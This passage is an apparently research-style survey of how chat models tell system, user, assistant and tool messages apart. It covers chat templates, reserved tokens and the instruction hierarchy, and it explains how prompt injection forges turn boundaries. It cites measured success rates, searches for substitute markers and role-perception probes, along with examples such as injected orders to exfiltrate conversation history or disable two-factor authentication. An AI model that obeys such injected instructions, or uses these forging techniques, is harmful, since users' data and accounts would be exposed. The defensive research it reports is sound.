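# Authenticating message roles in language model inputs

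## What message roles are and what authenticating them would require

A message role is the claimed source of a piece of text in a conversation with a chat model, a large language model trained to answer in turns. Four roles are in general use. A system message carries standing instructions from the operator of the service, and a user message carries a request from the person using it. An assistant message holds the model's own earlier output, and a tool message holds what a program returned when the model called it, such as search results or the contents of a file. OpenAI also has a developer role for the business that built an application on the model. A developer message works like a second system message of lower rank.

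Developers train models to give these sources different weight, so anyone who can make text appear to come from a higher-priority role gains influence over what the model does. Authenticating roles means preventing such impersonation, or at least making it detectable. Computer security's long-established methods for proving where a message came from do not carry over directly, because the model receives a single sequence of tokens, the small units of text that models process, rather than separate messages. The boundaries between messages are themselves tokens in that sequence.

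### From a list of messages to one sequence

*The Instruction Hierarchy*, a paper from OpenAI (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), includes a short exchange that contains all four roles. The system message tells a chatbot that it can search the web. The user asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won their basketball game last night. The model issues a search command, and the search tool returns two results. One gives the score, 121 to 105, and the other contains an order to email the user's conversation history to a stranger. The model ignores the order and replies that the 76ers won.

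The application stores this exchange as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. A program called the chat template then turns the list into a single text. *Key Concepts*, part of the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, describes a widely used format. For each message, the template writes a marker that opens the turn, the name of the role as an ordinary word, a line break, the content, and a marker that closes the turn. The chatbot's instructions become one block, and the question about the game becomes the next.

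Qwen's template puts the search results in a block that opens with the word "user", rather than in a block of their own. A pair of text tags inside the block identifies them as a tool response, and the documentation calls them "special user messages". An entry that the application labelled as tool output therefore reaches the model as a user turn, and only the inner tags distinguish it from an ordinary user message.

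The template usually adds the opening of an assistant turn at the end of the text. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens, so without that opening it may carry on writing the user's message instead of answering it.

The tokenizer now cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. Qwen's tokenizer splits the word "tokenization" into "token" and "ization". An English token averages three to four characters. Qwen's vocabulary has 151,646 entries, of which 151,643 are pieces of text. The other three mark the end of a document, the start of a turn and the end of a turn. These are reserved tokens, which are meant only for structure and which ordinary message text should never be able to produce. The role names are not reserved, so the "user" that labels a turn is the same token as the "user" in any sentence about users.

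The model receives a list of numbers and has nothing else from which to determine who wrote what. The role markers get their meaning only from training. Hugging Face shows two chat models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B, that use entirely different markers, and warns that either would perform far worse with the wrong ones.

Customers of a hosted model do not see any of this. They send structured requests, and the provider applies the template. The request formats differ in how much of the role distinction they keep, as He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, set out:

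| Interface | System | User | Assistant | Tool results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Chat Completions | system and developer messages | user messages | assistant messages | tool messages |
| OpenAI Responses | system and developer messages | user messages | assistant messages | separate function-output items |
| Anthropic Messages | system instructions | ordinary content in user messages | assistant messages | marked blocks inside user messages |
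| Google Gemini Interactions | system instruction | user input | model output | separate function-result items |

### The order of authority, and prompt injection

Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy because models of the time gave roughly equal weight to every instruction in the sequence. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. The hierarchy ranks system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs. A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it fits with the higher ones. For example, a user may ask a car-sales bot to speak Spanish, but may not turn it into a gardening helper.

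They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo this ranking with two kinds of examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, spread the parts over different roles, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if the lower-ranking text were absent. The training improved resistance to attempts to extract the system message by 63%. It also improved resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training, by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. However, it also made the model refuse some harmless requests.

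OpenAI currently ranks roles by priority in the order system, developer, user, tool. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines this priority exactly. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the set of responses that the *i*-th role's instructions allow, counting from the top. If *B*ᵢ₋₁ and *C*ᵢ overlap, *B*ᵢ is their overlap. Otherwise, *B*ᵢ is *B*ᵢ₋₁, and the model should ignore the *i*-th role's instructions. Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN. If the user demands the PIN, no permitted response satisfies the demand, so the model should ignore it. If the user asks for a reply in capital letters, some permitted responses satisfy the request, so the model should choose one of those.

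The definition specifies what should happen once the model knows that a sentence came from the user, but not how the model could know this.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, adds a top level of rules that no message can override. It gives no inherent authority to assistant messages, tool messages, or quoted text inside any message. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no changes to this order in August 2026. Anthropic publishes a related ranking for its Claude models, which He and colleagues note is explicitly not strict. Even as defined, a role only loosely indicates where text came from. The Model Spec's user role covers what end users type, but it also serves as "a catch-all" for other data that OpenAI wants the model to have.

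The hierarchy is mainly meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in the model's input to subvert what the application's designer intended. An injection is direct when the end user types it and indirect when it arrives through an outside source, such as a web page or an email. The order hidden in the basketball results was indirect, and it didn't imitate a message with a different role. Other injections do this with a forged turn, which is text inside one message that looks like the start of another, so that part of a web page might look like a new request from the user. Reliable role labels would expose forged turns, but they help against an order like the one in the basketball results only if the model also declines to follow orders in tool output.

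Training has made models better at this but not dependable, because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs to find only one case where the model still fails. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against a second model that kept generating new conflicting messages, and its average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%.

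### Three links that must all hold

A role is authenticated, in the sense that matters for security, only if three things are true together:

- **Origin:** the message came from the source that its role claims.
- **Delivery:** the role label reaches the model unaltered.
- **Effect:** the model acts on the label.

Each can fail while everything else works.

Only origin failed in the coding agents that He and colleagues tested. Such an agent consists of a model and a program, often called a harness, that assembles the model's input. When the main agent hands part of a job to a helper agent, the harness gives the helper its task as a user message. If the main agent took the task from a file that an attacker wrote, the attacker's words now carry a real user label. In one comparison, the same model refused a dangerous request that it read in a file but carried it out when the main agent delegated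 it. A separate model that reviews risky actions rated this one as high risk but approved it because the record listed the user as having consented. The label reached both models intact and they acted on it, but the harness had attached it to words that didn't come from the user.

Delivery can fail when a real user pastes in a document that happens to contain the characters of a turn marker. The application correctly files the whole text as a user message. But Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relayed a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that tokenizers may convert such characters into the reserved token. Karpathy compared the result to SQL injection, in which text typed into a website form runs as a database command. After the conversion, the sequence contains a boundary that no application put there, and a model that follows labels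 perfectly will follow the false one. Later tokenizer settings can prevent the conversion.

A correct role label can fail to have its effect even without an attacker. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on pairs of instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as two different ways of capitalizing a name. When an operator's instruction was placed first in the system message, every Qwen model favored the later instruction in most conflicts. Of the replies from Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off that followed either instruction, only about 6% followed the operator's. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which the company trained on the hierarchy, mostly followed the operator's instruction. The labels were correct in all these trials. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models also infer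 a role from how a text sounds, so forgery makes the problem worse.

### Tags, signatures and replay

The simplest cryptographic tool for verifying the origin of a message is the message authentication code, or MAC. The sender and receiver share a secret key *k*. The sender uses a public algorithm to compute a short tag, *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*), from the key and the message *m*, and sends the tag with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and checks that the two tags match. They won't match if even one character of *m* has changed, and nobody without *k* can feasibly compute a valid tag for a new message. But anyone who can check a tag can also make one, so if a user's device and an agent's harness share a key, a valid tag shows that one of them produced the message but not which one.

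A digital signature removes that ambiguity. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Making a signature requires the private key, but anyone with the public key can check it. This is useful when one author has many readers, such as when a company publishes a file for thousands of people to download. The readers need a trustworthy way to learn which public key is the company's, and the company has to keep its private key secret.

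Encryption alone hides a message but doesn't protect it from being changed. With some ciphers, an attacker who flips one bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit of the decrypted message, even without being able to read it. Authenticated encryption adds a tag that lets the receiver detect and reject altered text. Common versions also accept associated data, which stays readable but is protected from changes by the same tag. This data could include a role name or a conversation number.

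None of these tools stops replay, the presentation of a genuine, correctly authenticated item in a place or session where it does not belong. Suppose that a user once approved a payment with the words "yes, go ahead", and that the message carries a valid tag. An attacker who copies message and tag into another conversation has an approval that passes every check. The defence is to compute the tag over the context as well as the words:

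*t* = MAC(*k*, role, conversation, position, content)

The copied approval now fails because its tag is tied to a different conversation. The receiver must also refuse a second message for a position already taken. The encoding must fix where each field ends, or an attacker could shift characters from one field to the next. If the tag didn't cover the role, it would still prove that the text is genuine, but anyone could move that text from a tool message to a user message.

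An authentication tag protects a message only until a program checks it. The template, tokenizer and model all process the message after that check. The template or tokenizer can still drop the role label from a signed user message, and even a label that reaches the model may not affect its output.

### Four attackers

How much any of this achieves depends on what the attacker controls, which depends partly on who runs the model. Many commercial models run only on servers belonging to their developers or their developers' partners. Open-weight models, such as Qwen and gpt-oss, have trained parameters (the numbers that determine their behaviour) that are available for download. Someone who self-hosts such a model, meaning they run it on hardware they own or rent, also runs the software that turns messages into tokens. For gpt-oss, OpenAI supplies a library that takes messages with system,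 developer and user roles and returns the token sequence, but self-hosters don't have to use it.

The **content author** writes text that a tool will return, such as a web page, an email, or a comment in a code file. This attacker controls the words inside a tool message, but not the message's role field or anything outside the message. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker of this kind, who sets up a website or sends an email and waits for an agent to read it.

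The **client** sends requests to the model's programming interface and fills in both the text and the role of each message. According to OpenAI, developers may submit any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages that the model never wrote. OpenAI reserves system messages for itself. A client that runs its own tools also reports their results. A person typing into a chat window has much less control than a client, because the application decides which role the typed text gets.

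The **distributor** republishes model files, and can change the parameters, the tokenizer settings or the chat template before others download them. Changing a template takes little effort and is often harmless. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, a page on Hugging Face's site, offers replacement templates for people who host Qwen models themselves. They install one by pasting it into a settings panel or replacing one string in a configuration file. A malicious distributor could change the template in the same way to alter how every later conversation is labelled, without seeing any of those conversations.

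The **hostile host** runs the model and controls the machine. It can write the token sequence by hand, skip any check, or edit the parameters. Ordinary software offers some of this control. Hugging Face documents a setting that lets the caller write the beginning of the assistant's reply, which the model then continues as its own, and for some reasoning models the caller can also write the beginning of the private reasoning. If the hostile host is a cloud company, its customers need protection. If it is a person with a downloaded model, those who need protection are the developer whose rules that person wants to remove and anyone the model's output could harm.

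### What a proven source leaves open

Authentication establishes who sent a message, not whether the model should do what it asks. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who wants help making a bomb. The request may be genuine, but the model should still put its safety limits first. Edelman and colleagues sent models malicious tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment for AI agents, as true user messages. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of them and Gemini 3 Pro 66.6%. Every request correctly had the user role, so the differences came from what the requests asked for and from the models' other training.

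Tool results raise a similar problem. The web page in the basketball example did contain the instruction to send the user's conversation elsewhere. A signature from the search engine would have confirmed that it had returned this text, but would not have made the text any less hostile.

A single message can also mix text from different sources. In one Model Spec example, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for a summary, and the article's last line tells the assistant to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them. Although the user sent every word, OpenAI wants the model to write the summary and ask whether the last line was intentional, which requires judging what the user meant.

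A model also cannot ignore all instructions in tool output, because users often want it to follow them. A programmer who asks for a new feature expects a coding agent to follow the project's instruction files. In another case from the Model Spec, a user tells the assistant to apply the security steps on the company's internal wiki, but an intruder has added a step that turns off two-factor authentication. The user's instruction is genuine, and the page does come from the company's server. If the server signs whatever it sends out, its signature will be valid on the altered page too. The change would be detectable only if the IT staff signed each page themselves, with a key that the server does not hold.

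## Reserved tokens as role boundaries

A mark that separates messages works only if the text inside a message can't reproduce it, which rules out ordinary punctuation. Suppose a developer puts a customer's email between two rows of hash signs and tells the model to treat everything between the rows as data. If the customer types a row of hash signs in the email, the data section ends early and the rest of the email appears to come from the developer. As Willison explains in *Delimiters won’t save you from prompt injection*, any difference between delimited text and other text "is flattened down" to a sequence of integers.

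One fix is to make the boundary unguessable. Salesforce's *Use Random Sequence Enclosures and Prompt Sandwiching*, a guide for developers, recommends wrapping untrusted text in a random string that the application generates anew for each request. Someone who wrote a web page before the request can't have known the string. But the model wasn't trained on the string either, so the prompt has to include an instruction explaining what it means. That instruction is ordinary text, which other ordinary text may override. The string also has to stay secret for as long as an attacker can add text to the same request.

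The spelling of a reserved token doesn't have to be secret, because typing it doesn't produce the token on a correctly configured server. Developers also train the model on the token at every real boundary, so the token's meaning doesn't depend on an instruction in the prompt.

### ChatML and the two encodings of a marker

In March 2023 OpenAI released the ChatGPT API along with a format called Chat Markup Language, or ChatML. Qwen's layout of start marker, role name, content and end marker follows this format. *ChatML and the ChatGPT API*, Rickard's note from the day of the release, reproduces OpenAI's example, a list in which each marker is an object labelled "token" and everything else is a plain string. A program can therefore tell structure from content without looking at the content.

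Developers couldn't submit such lists. OpenAI's announcement, which Keshwani quotes, mentioned ChatML only as the raw format beneath the interface. OpenAI's documentation also showed the same conversation as a single string and called that form unsafe because a user could type the marker syntax. It compared the risk to SQL injection more than a year before Karpathy did.

The comparison with SQL injection fits forged markers but not prompt injection as a whole. A database that receives a command and its data separately won't run the data as a command, because its parser follows fixed rules. A model can still follow an instruction in the data, even when the boundary is marked perfectly. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that the comparison is dangerous because it can lead people to defences that don't work.

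Willison gives an example of the two encodings from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The marker that opens the assistant's turn consists of the word "assistant" with a vertical bar and an angle bracket on each side. Its 13 characters can reach the model in two ways:

| Encoding | Token ids |
|---|---|
| Reserved token | 32001 |
| Ordinary text | 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989, 29958 |

The six ids in the lower row stand for the opening bracket, a bar, the two halves of "assistant", another bar and the closing bracket. Both rows decode to the same text, so they look identical in a log that stores only text. The model, however, uses each id to look up a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The reserved id has a single vector learned from the start of real assistant turns, while the other six ids have vectors learned from wherever those characters occurred in ordinary writing.

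### The guarantee and its conditions

Let *R* be the set of reserved tokens and *E* the function that the server uses to turn message content into tokens. The guarantee is:

for every string *x*, *E*(*x*) contains no member of *R*.

Only the template then supplies reserved tokens. The number and order of the boundaries depend on the list of messages, not on what the messages contain. Role names are ordinary words, but they are protected too, because "system" names a role only directly after a marker that opens a turn, and message content can't supply that marker. Repeated attempts don't help an attacker, because no input produces a reserved token.

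Most tokenizers can provide this guarantee. They normally first scan the text for the spellings of special tokens and replace each with its id. They then split the remaining text into small pieces and repeatedly join common pairs. Joining produces only tokens from the base vocabulary, which usually excludes reserved tokens. If the server skips the scan when it encodes message content, that content cannot produce reserved ids.

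The server has to do the tokenizing, because a client that could submit token ids could include the reserved ones. The server also needs an unaltered tokenizer. NVIDIA notes that tokenizer files are plain text, which anyone with sufficient access can edit.

Software must tokenize message text separately from role markers. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, describes a program that tokenizes the text of each message by itself and then adds the markers. If software first renders the whole conversation as one string, the tokenizer can't distinguish a marker added by the template from one copied from a web page, because both are the same characters. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a version of vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models, and found that markers typed into a user message or a tool result reached the model as reserved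 tokens.

Some hosted services refuse any input that contains a marker, and other systems delete the marker. Both approaches cause trouble for a programmer who wants to ask about chat templates. Encoding the marker as ordinary text keeps the input intact and still prevents the marker from being encoded as the reserved id.

Finally, the protection must cover every structural token. Since August 2023, Hugging Face's tokenizers have had an option that encodes the spellings of special tokens as ordinary text, but it applies only to tokens that a model's configuration declares special. Many configurations list the markers for tool calls and tool results as ordinary added tokens. Qwen3's configuration does this with the tags that separate tool results from other user text. Even with the option on, the tokenizer still encodes each of these tags as a single structural token, and it gives no warning.

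To see how common the gap is, Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face whose tokenizers loaded without custom code, and found 67 distinct configurations. With the option switched on, an attacker could still produce at least one tool or reasoning marker in 33 of these configurations, which cover 255 of the models. Those 33 had a median of four exposed markers. Llama-3.1 and gpt-oss had none.

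Their remedy is to remove the scanning step for untrusted text and leave the rest of the tokenizer unchanged. The shortcut of calling the pair-joining step directly drops leading spaces and returns nothing for emoji, though it passes tests on marker strings. In Kimi-K2, five tool markers are in the base vocabulary, so joining could still produce them. For that model, the encoder looks for the shortest token sequence that avoids the forbidden ids. Such a sequence always exists because every byte has its own token. The main version changed no tokens in 545 ordinary tool outputs from AgentDojo.

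The guarantee covers text that enters the model, not tokens that the model generates. Carlini found in *little bobby endoftext* that GPT-4 ignored the end-of-document marker when a user typed it. When GPT-4 generated the token, it ended the current document and began a new one. A server therefore also has to control what happens after the model generates a reserved token.

### How much authority the reserved token carries

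Keeping reserved tokens out of untrusted text would achieve little if models reacted the same way to a marker spelled out in ordinary tokens. Zhan and colleagues measured the difference with InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent reads a simulated tool result containing an attacker's instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent's next step calls the tool the attacker named. That tool does damage in direct-harm cases and sends out the user's private data in data-stealing cases.

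The attacker's text included a forged turn that imitated the end of the tool result and a new system message. The researchers ran each case with the forged markers as reserved tokens and again with the markers split into ordinary tokens, and the two inputs matched byte for byte.

Splitting the markers also lengthened the input by 7 to 33 tokens, which could have affected the model by itself. A third version controlled for this. It kept the reserved tokens but broke ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result into unusual pieces until the input had as many tokens as the split version. The researchers defined the gap as

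Δ = success rate (reserved, same length) − success rate (split).

They used 400 cases for each model and type of attack and repeated every run three to five times. The table gives success rates in percent and gaps in percentage points. In the "plain words" column, the forged turn used labels such as "System:" instead of markers.

| Attack | Model | Plain words | Split | Reserved, same length | Reserved | Δ |
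|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
| Direct harm | GLM-4.5 | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| Direct harm | Seed-OSS-36B | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
| Direct harm | Qwen3-8B | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| Data stealing | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| Data stealing | GLM-4.5 | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
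| Data stealing | Seed-OSS-36B | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |
| Data stealing | Qwen3-8B | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |

Removing the reserved ids lowered the success rate of forged turns by 39 to 66 points on Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS. The extra tokens alone changed it by at most 1.7 points. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS, a forged turn with split markers worked less well than one in plain words. The large gaps persisted when the researchers changed the sample of cases, put the extra tokens next to the markers, or ran Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS on different software.

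Unlike the other models, Qwen3-8B had a gap of only 8 points for direct harm and no significant gap for data stealing. The attack's effect on it depended mostly on the spelling of the markers. When the first letter of each split marker was capitalized, the direct-harm attack lost 39 points on Qwen3-8B but less than 10 on every other model. The gap also depended on the exact form of the forged turn. Of two further versions tested on Qwen3-8B, one had a gap of about 19 points and the other had none.

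Part of the explanation is that Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it acts. With reasoning switched off, attacks with reserved tokens succeeded about as often as before, but success with split markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%. The direct-harm gap grew from 8 points to about 50. The model apparently needs to reason to recognize a turn boundary from its spelling, but not to recognize one from a reserved token.

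The effect was smaller in complete tasks. On 409 pairings of a user task with an injected goal in AgentDojo, the gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for the larger Qwen3-32B. Llama-3.1's rate in the banking tasks fell from 22.5% to 6.7%. The defence showed no sign of making the agents worse at legitimate work. When there was no attack, they completed 69.0% of tasks with the defence and 64.9% without it, a difference within the noise.

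Tool markers also carried some authority. A forged turn made only of tool markers that the Hugging Face option misses had gaps of 9.4 to 19.9 points on the four tested models that declare such markers. It succeeded less often than the forged system message.

### The vector behind the marker

The researchers also tested whether the effect came from the reserved token's vector by replacing only the vectors at the marker positions and leaving every token in place. On Llama-3.1, using the average of the vectors for the marker's ordinary pieces reduced direct-harm success from 98.2% to 58.4%. Using the vector of the nearest ordinary token, the one pointing in the most similar direction, gave 98.4%. Using the vector of an unrelated reserved token, which normally introduces calls to built-in tools, gave 96.1%. A sufficiently similar vector, or that of another control token, can therefore replace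 the marker's own vector in Llama-3.1.

The replacements had much less effect on Qwen3-8B, as expected from the small gap. Success was 84.1% with the original vectors and 78.2% with the nearest ordinary ones.

This authority seems to come from chat training. Zhan and colleagues compared three chat models with the base models they were trained from. All three chat models leaned more strongly towards the attacker's tool when the forged markers were reserved tokens, but none of the base models did. During chat training, a reserved marker appears only where a turn really begins or ends, so a model can learn to treat it as reliable.

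### An earlier result that found no effect

Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had reached the opposite conclusion about Qwen3-8B in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*. Breaking the markers of a forged turn into single characters lowered the probability that the model would produce the attacker's tool call only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Removing the brackets around the markers lowered it to 0.05%. They concluded that the attack depends on text shaped like a tag, not on particular special tokens.

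Zhan and colleagues traced the disagreement to the measurement, because Deng and colleagues had used only cases in which the forged turn already succeeded and a plain injection failed. When Zhan and colleagues selected their own cases in a similar way, Qwen3-8B gave the attacker's tool a probability above 99% in every one, so the measurement could barely show a drop. The probability changed from 99.998% to 99.860%, which reproduced the earlier result. On Llama-3.1, the same measurement showed a drop from 95.5% to 55.7%.

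In their version of the measurement, Deng and colleagues wrote the opening of a tool call for the model and recorded which tool it would name next. This shows which tool the model would choose once it is making a call, but not whether it would have made one. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own replies, splitting the markers into characters reduced the attacker's success by 54 points. Deng and colleagues were right that the shape of the text affects this model, but their evidence didn't show that the reserved token has no effect.

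### Attackers who do without the reserved token

An attacker who knows about the defence can stop using the real markers. Zhan and colleagues generated 115 to 133 alternative spellings of them for each model, none containing a reserved token. They chose the most successful spelling on one set of cases and tested it on another. The table shows the attacker's best direct-harm success rate in percent. The middle column covers six simple spelling changes they had fixed in advance.

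| Model | No defence | Defence, six simple changes | Defence, full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0 | 52.8 | 92.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0 | 26.3 | 70.4 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8 | 33.0 | 72.6 |

The search brought the attack to within 1.6 to 12.2 points of its undefended strength. On every model except Qwen3-8B, the best substitute was an ordinary token whose vector lay close to that of the real marker, which is consistent with the replacement test on Llama-3.1. No reserved token got into the tool result, so the guarantee that attackers can't copy the real marker held throughout, but the models still treated the substitutes as boundaries.

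A patent that predates ChatML describes a stricter separation. Preamble (2024), an AI security startup, announced the grant in October 2024 but had first filed in May 2022. By then, according to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), the company had found prompt injection weaknesses in GPT-3 and other models and reported the GPT-3 ones to OpenAI. *Mitigation for prompt injection in A.I. models capable of accepting text input* (Cefalu, McHugh and Heichman, 2026), a later patent in the same family, sets out the design in full. Trusted and untrusted text use "incompatible token sets", each with its own dictionary. The word "ignore" would have one id in a developer's prompt and a different one in a web page, so every token would show whether it came from trusted or untrusted text.

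The inventors compare this to hardware that marks areas of memory as data so that the processor won't run anything stored there. Unlike a processor, which enforces this rule mechanically, a language model has to learn it. The patent proposes penalizing the model in training whenever it acts on an instruction that contains even one untrusted token.

With separate dictionaries, an attacker couldn't use any token that the model has learned from trusted text, including the near neighbours that the search exploited. Training could still place the two dictionaries' vectors close together, however. A full second dictionary for Qwen would add more than 150,000 entries, and the model would have to learn each word twice. Two dictionaries also fit four roles poorly, because a user's request is less trusted than a system message but the model is still supposed to act on it. The patent uses tags on the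 tokens to mark finer grades of trust, such as an authenticated bot or a trained operator. It reports no experiments with a model trained on separate dictionaries.

### A phrase reserved by filtering

Reserving tokens can also let a developer prove its identity to its own model. Lukas Finnveden's *Being honest with AIs*, an essay published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains why a developer might want this. If a model had goals that its developer didn't intend, the developer might offer it something in return for evidence about those goals. The model would have good reason to doubt the offer, because developers often test models with invented scenarios and any user can claim to speak for the company.

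Finnveden proposes that a company choose an "honesty string" and promise never to deceive a model when that string is in its input. The promise would not cover the original training text, where people may discuss the string and also say false things. The company would filter the string out of everyone else's requests by default, so it could publish the string without weakening it. Like a reserved token, the string is useful because the company controls who can put it in the model's input, though it does so with a filter instead of a special encoding.

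Finnveden knows of no scheme that would let a language model check a cryptographic proof, such as a digital signature, within its own forward pass, the computation that produces each next token. The model would have to rely on an outside program to check the proof. Finnveden guesses that protecting this program from tampering would be about as hard as filtering the string.

That may be so, but the string authenticates any text that accompanies it, unlike a signature, which covers particular words. Finnveden accepts that some employees could get around the filter, and they could attach the string to any statement.

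Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns the idea into detailed rules. It replaces the single string with a pair of tags, and the promise covers only the text between them. Only designated administrators may use the tags, and a compliance officer reviews the logs every quarter. The draft leaves open how to reserve the tags. The company could search all other inputs for the tags and similar strings, or it could create a dedicated token in its next large training run and filter out that token.

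A text filter gives a weaker guarantee than a reserved token. It has to block every variant the model might accept, such as odd spacing or different capitals, and the more variants it blocks, the more harmless text it catches. Forethought would also train the model to tell the real tags from garbled copies. A dedicated token would rule out exact copies, subject to the same conditions as any other reserved token. But Zhan and colleagues found effective substitutes by searching for similar vectors, and training on misspelled tags might not protect against those. An input filter also doesn't check the model's own output, so a user who persuades the model to write the tags can get them into the conversation unfiltered.

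No filter can stop someone from telling the model that the real honesty string is a different one. Finnveden proposes training models to trust only the string they learned from the company. The scheme also depends on the company controlling what goes into the model. If enforcement is weak, as it may be when much of a model's use happens outside an interface the company controls, Forethought says the company should train the model to understand this. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can type the string or insert the dedicated token, so the model couldn't use either to identify who was speaking.

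## Whether models believe the role label

When a server encodes message text correctly, no web page or email can produce a reserved token. It seems to follow that no web page or email can take on another role:

1. Only the chat template can write a role label.
2. The model works out who wrote each stretch of text from its role label.
3. Therefore, text can't acquire a role that the template didn't give it.

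The second step, which often goes unstated, is a claim about what the model learned in training, so no tokenizer setting can make it true. Zhan and colleagues' results with substitute markers, which contained no reserved tokens, are evidence against it.

Other researchers have tested this premise by measuring role perception, the role a model internally assigns to a stretch of text regardless of its label. Ye and colleagues use "role confusion" for a mismatch between the perceived role and the label. Edelman and colleagues use "role spoofing" for an attack that exploits this mismatch to impersonate the user.

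### Templates that only resemble the real one

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) compared two ways of putting an attacker's instruction into tool results. One used plain text with an attention-grabbing opening. The other put the same words inside a forged system turn and a forged user turn, written in the target model's own template. On AgentDojo, the average success rate across six open-weight models was 5.18% for plain text and 32.05% for the forged turns. On InjecAgent, the averages were 15.13% and 45.90%. For gpt-oss-120b on AgentDojo, the rate was 0.3% with plain text and 51.4% with the forged turns.

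Reserved tokens could explain much of this if the software converted the forged markers. They are less likely to explain the results Chang and colleagues got with other models' templates. Against a large Qwen3 model on AgentDojo, the attack succeeded 54.8% of the time with Qwen's own template and 47.0% with the similar template of Kimi-K2. With Grok-2's very different template, it succeeded 19.2% of the time, hardly more than the 17.5% for plain text. Qwen's template also worked on some closed models whose real templates are secret. It raised the success rate from 6.4% to 27.3% on GPT-4o and from 8.2% to 33.2% on Grok-3, but only from 8.2% to 10.1% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Randomly changing a tenth of the template's characters weakened the attack, but the altered template still beat plain text on all three models tested.

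The models seem to have responded to how closely these imitations resembled a turn boundary. A model that relied only on its own reserved tokens would have treated most of them as ordinary text.

### Measuring the perceived role

A model that follows instructions in a web page may have misclassified the page's text as the user's, or it may have classified the text correctly and followed the instructions anyway. Behaviour alone can't distinguish these cases, so Ye and colleagues examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. They trained role probes, simple linear classifiers that predict a token's role from its activations.

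Ordinary conversations would make poor training data for such a probe. User messages have user labels but also tend to sound like requests, so the probe could learn the style instead of the label. The researchers took 250 passages of web text for each model and wrapped every passage in the labels of five roles: system, user, assistant, tool, and the private reasoning that some models write before they answer. The words were the same in all five copies, so the probe could learn only what the labels did to the activations. For a token *t* with activations *h*ₜ, the probe outputs a probability for each role:

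*P*(role | *h*ₜ)

The researchers tested the probe on a short conversation about growing tomatoes, which they had generated with gpt-oss-20b. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning scored 85% on average for the reasoning role. With all labels removed, it scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside a single user message, the reasoning text still scored 85% for the reasoning role and only 2% for the user role.

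The probe could not have learned to associate a writing style with a role. Ye and colleagues therefore concluded that the model itself represents text labelled as reasoning and text that sounds like reasoning in the same way, and that style has a stronger effect than the label when the two conflict.

That was one conversation with one model, and Ye and colleagues note in a later write-up that gpt-oss-20b separates the roles unusually cleanly. However, they found the same pattern in 200 conversations with each of four models. This time they put the whole conversation inside a tool message, as if it came from a web page. The table gives average scores in percent for the text users wrote.

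| Model | User score, user label | User score, tool label | Tool score, tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 |

The tool label did have an effect, but it lowered the user score by only 3 to 12 points.

For system messages, position was the misleading cue. In gpt-oss-20b, unlabelled text at the start of the input scored close to 100% for the system role, while a correctly labelled system message that began at the hundredth token scored about 5%.

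Despite these scores, the activations may still contain information about the true source. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) trained a classifier to separate instructions from data when each had its own format, such as quotation marks, then tested it with the formats swapped. The classifier still scored as high as 0.924, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some information about the source can therefore survive a misleading format, although quotation marks disguise the source much less than a full imitation of a user's writing does.

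### Perceived role and attack success

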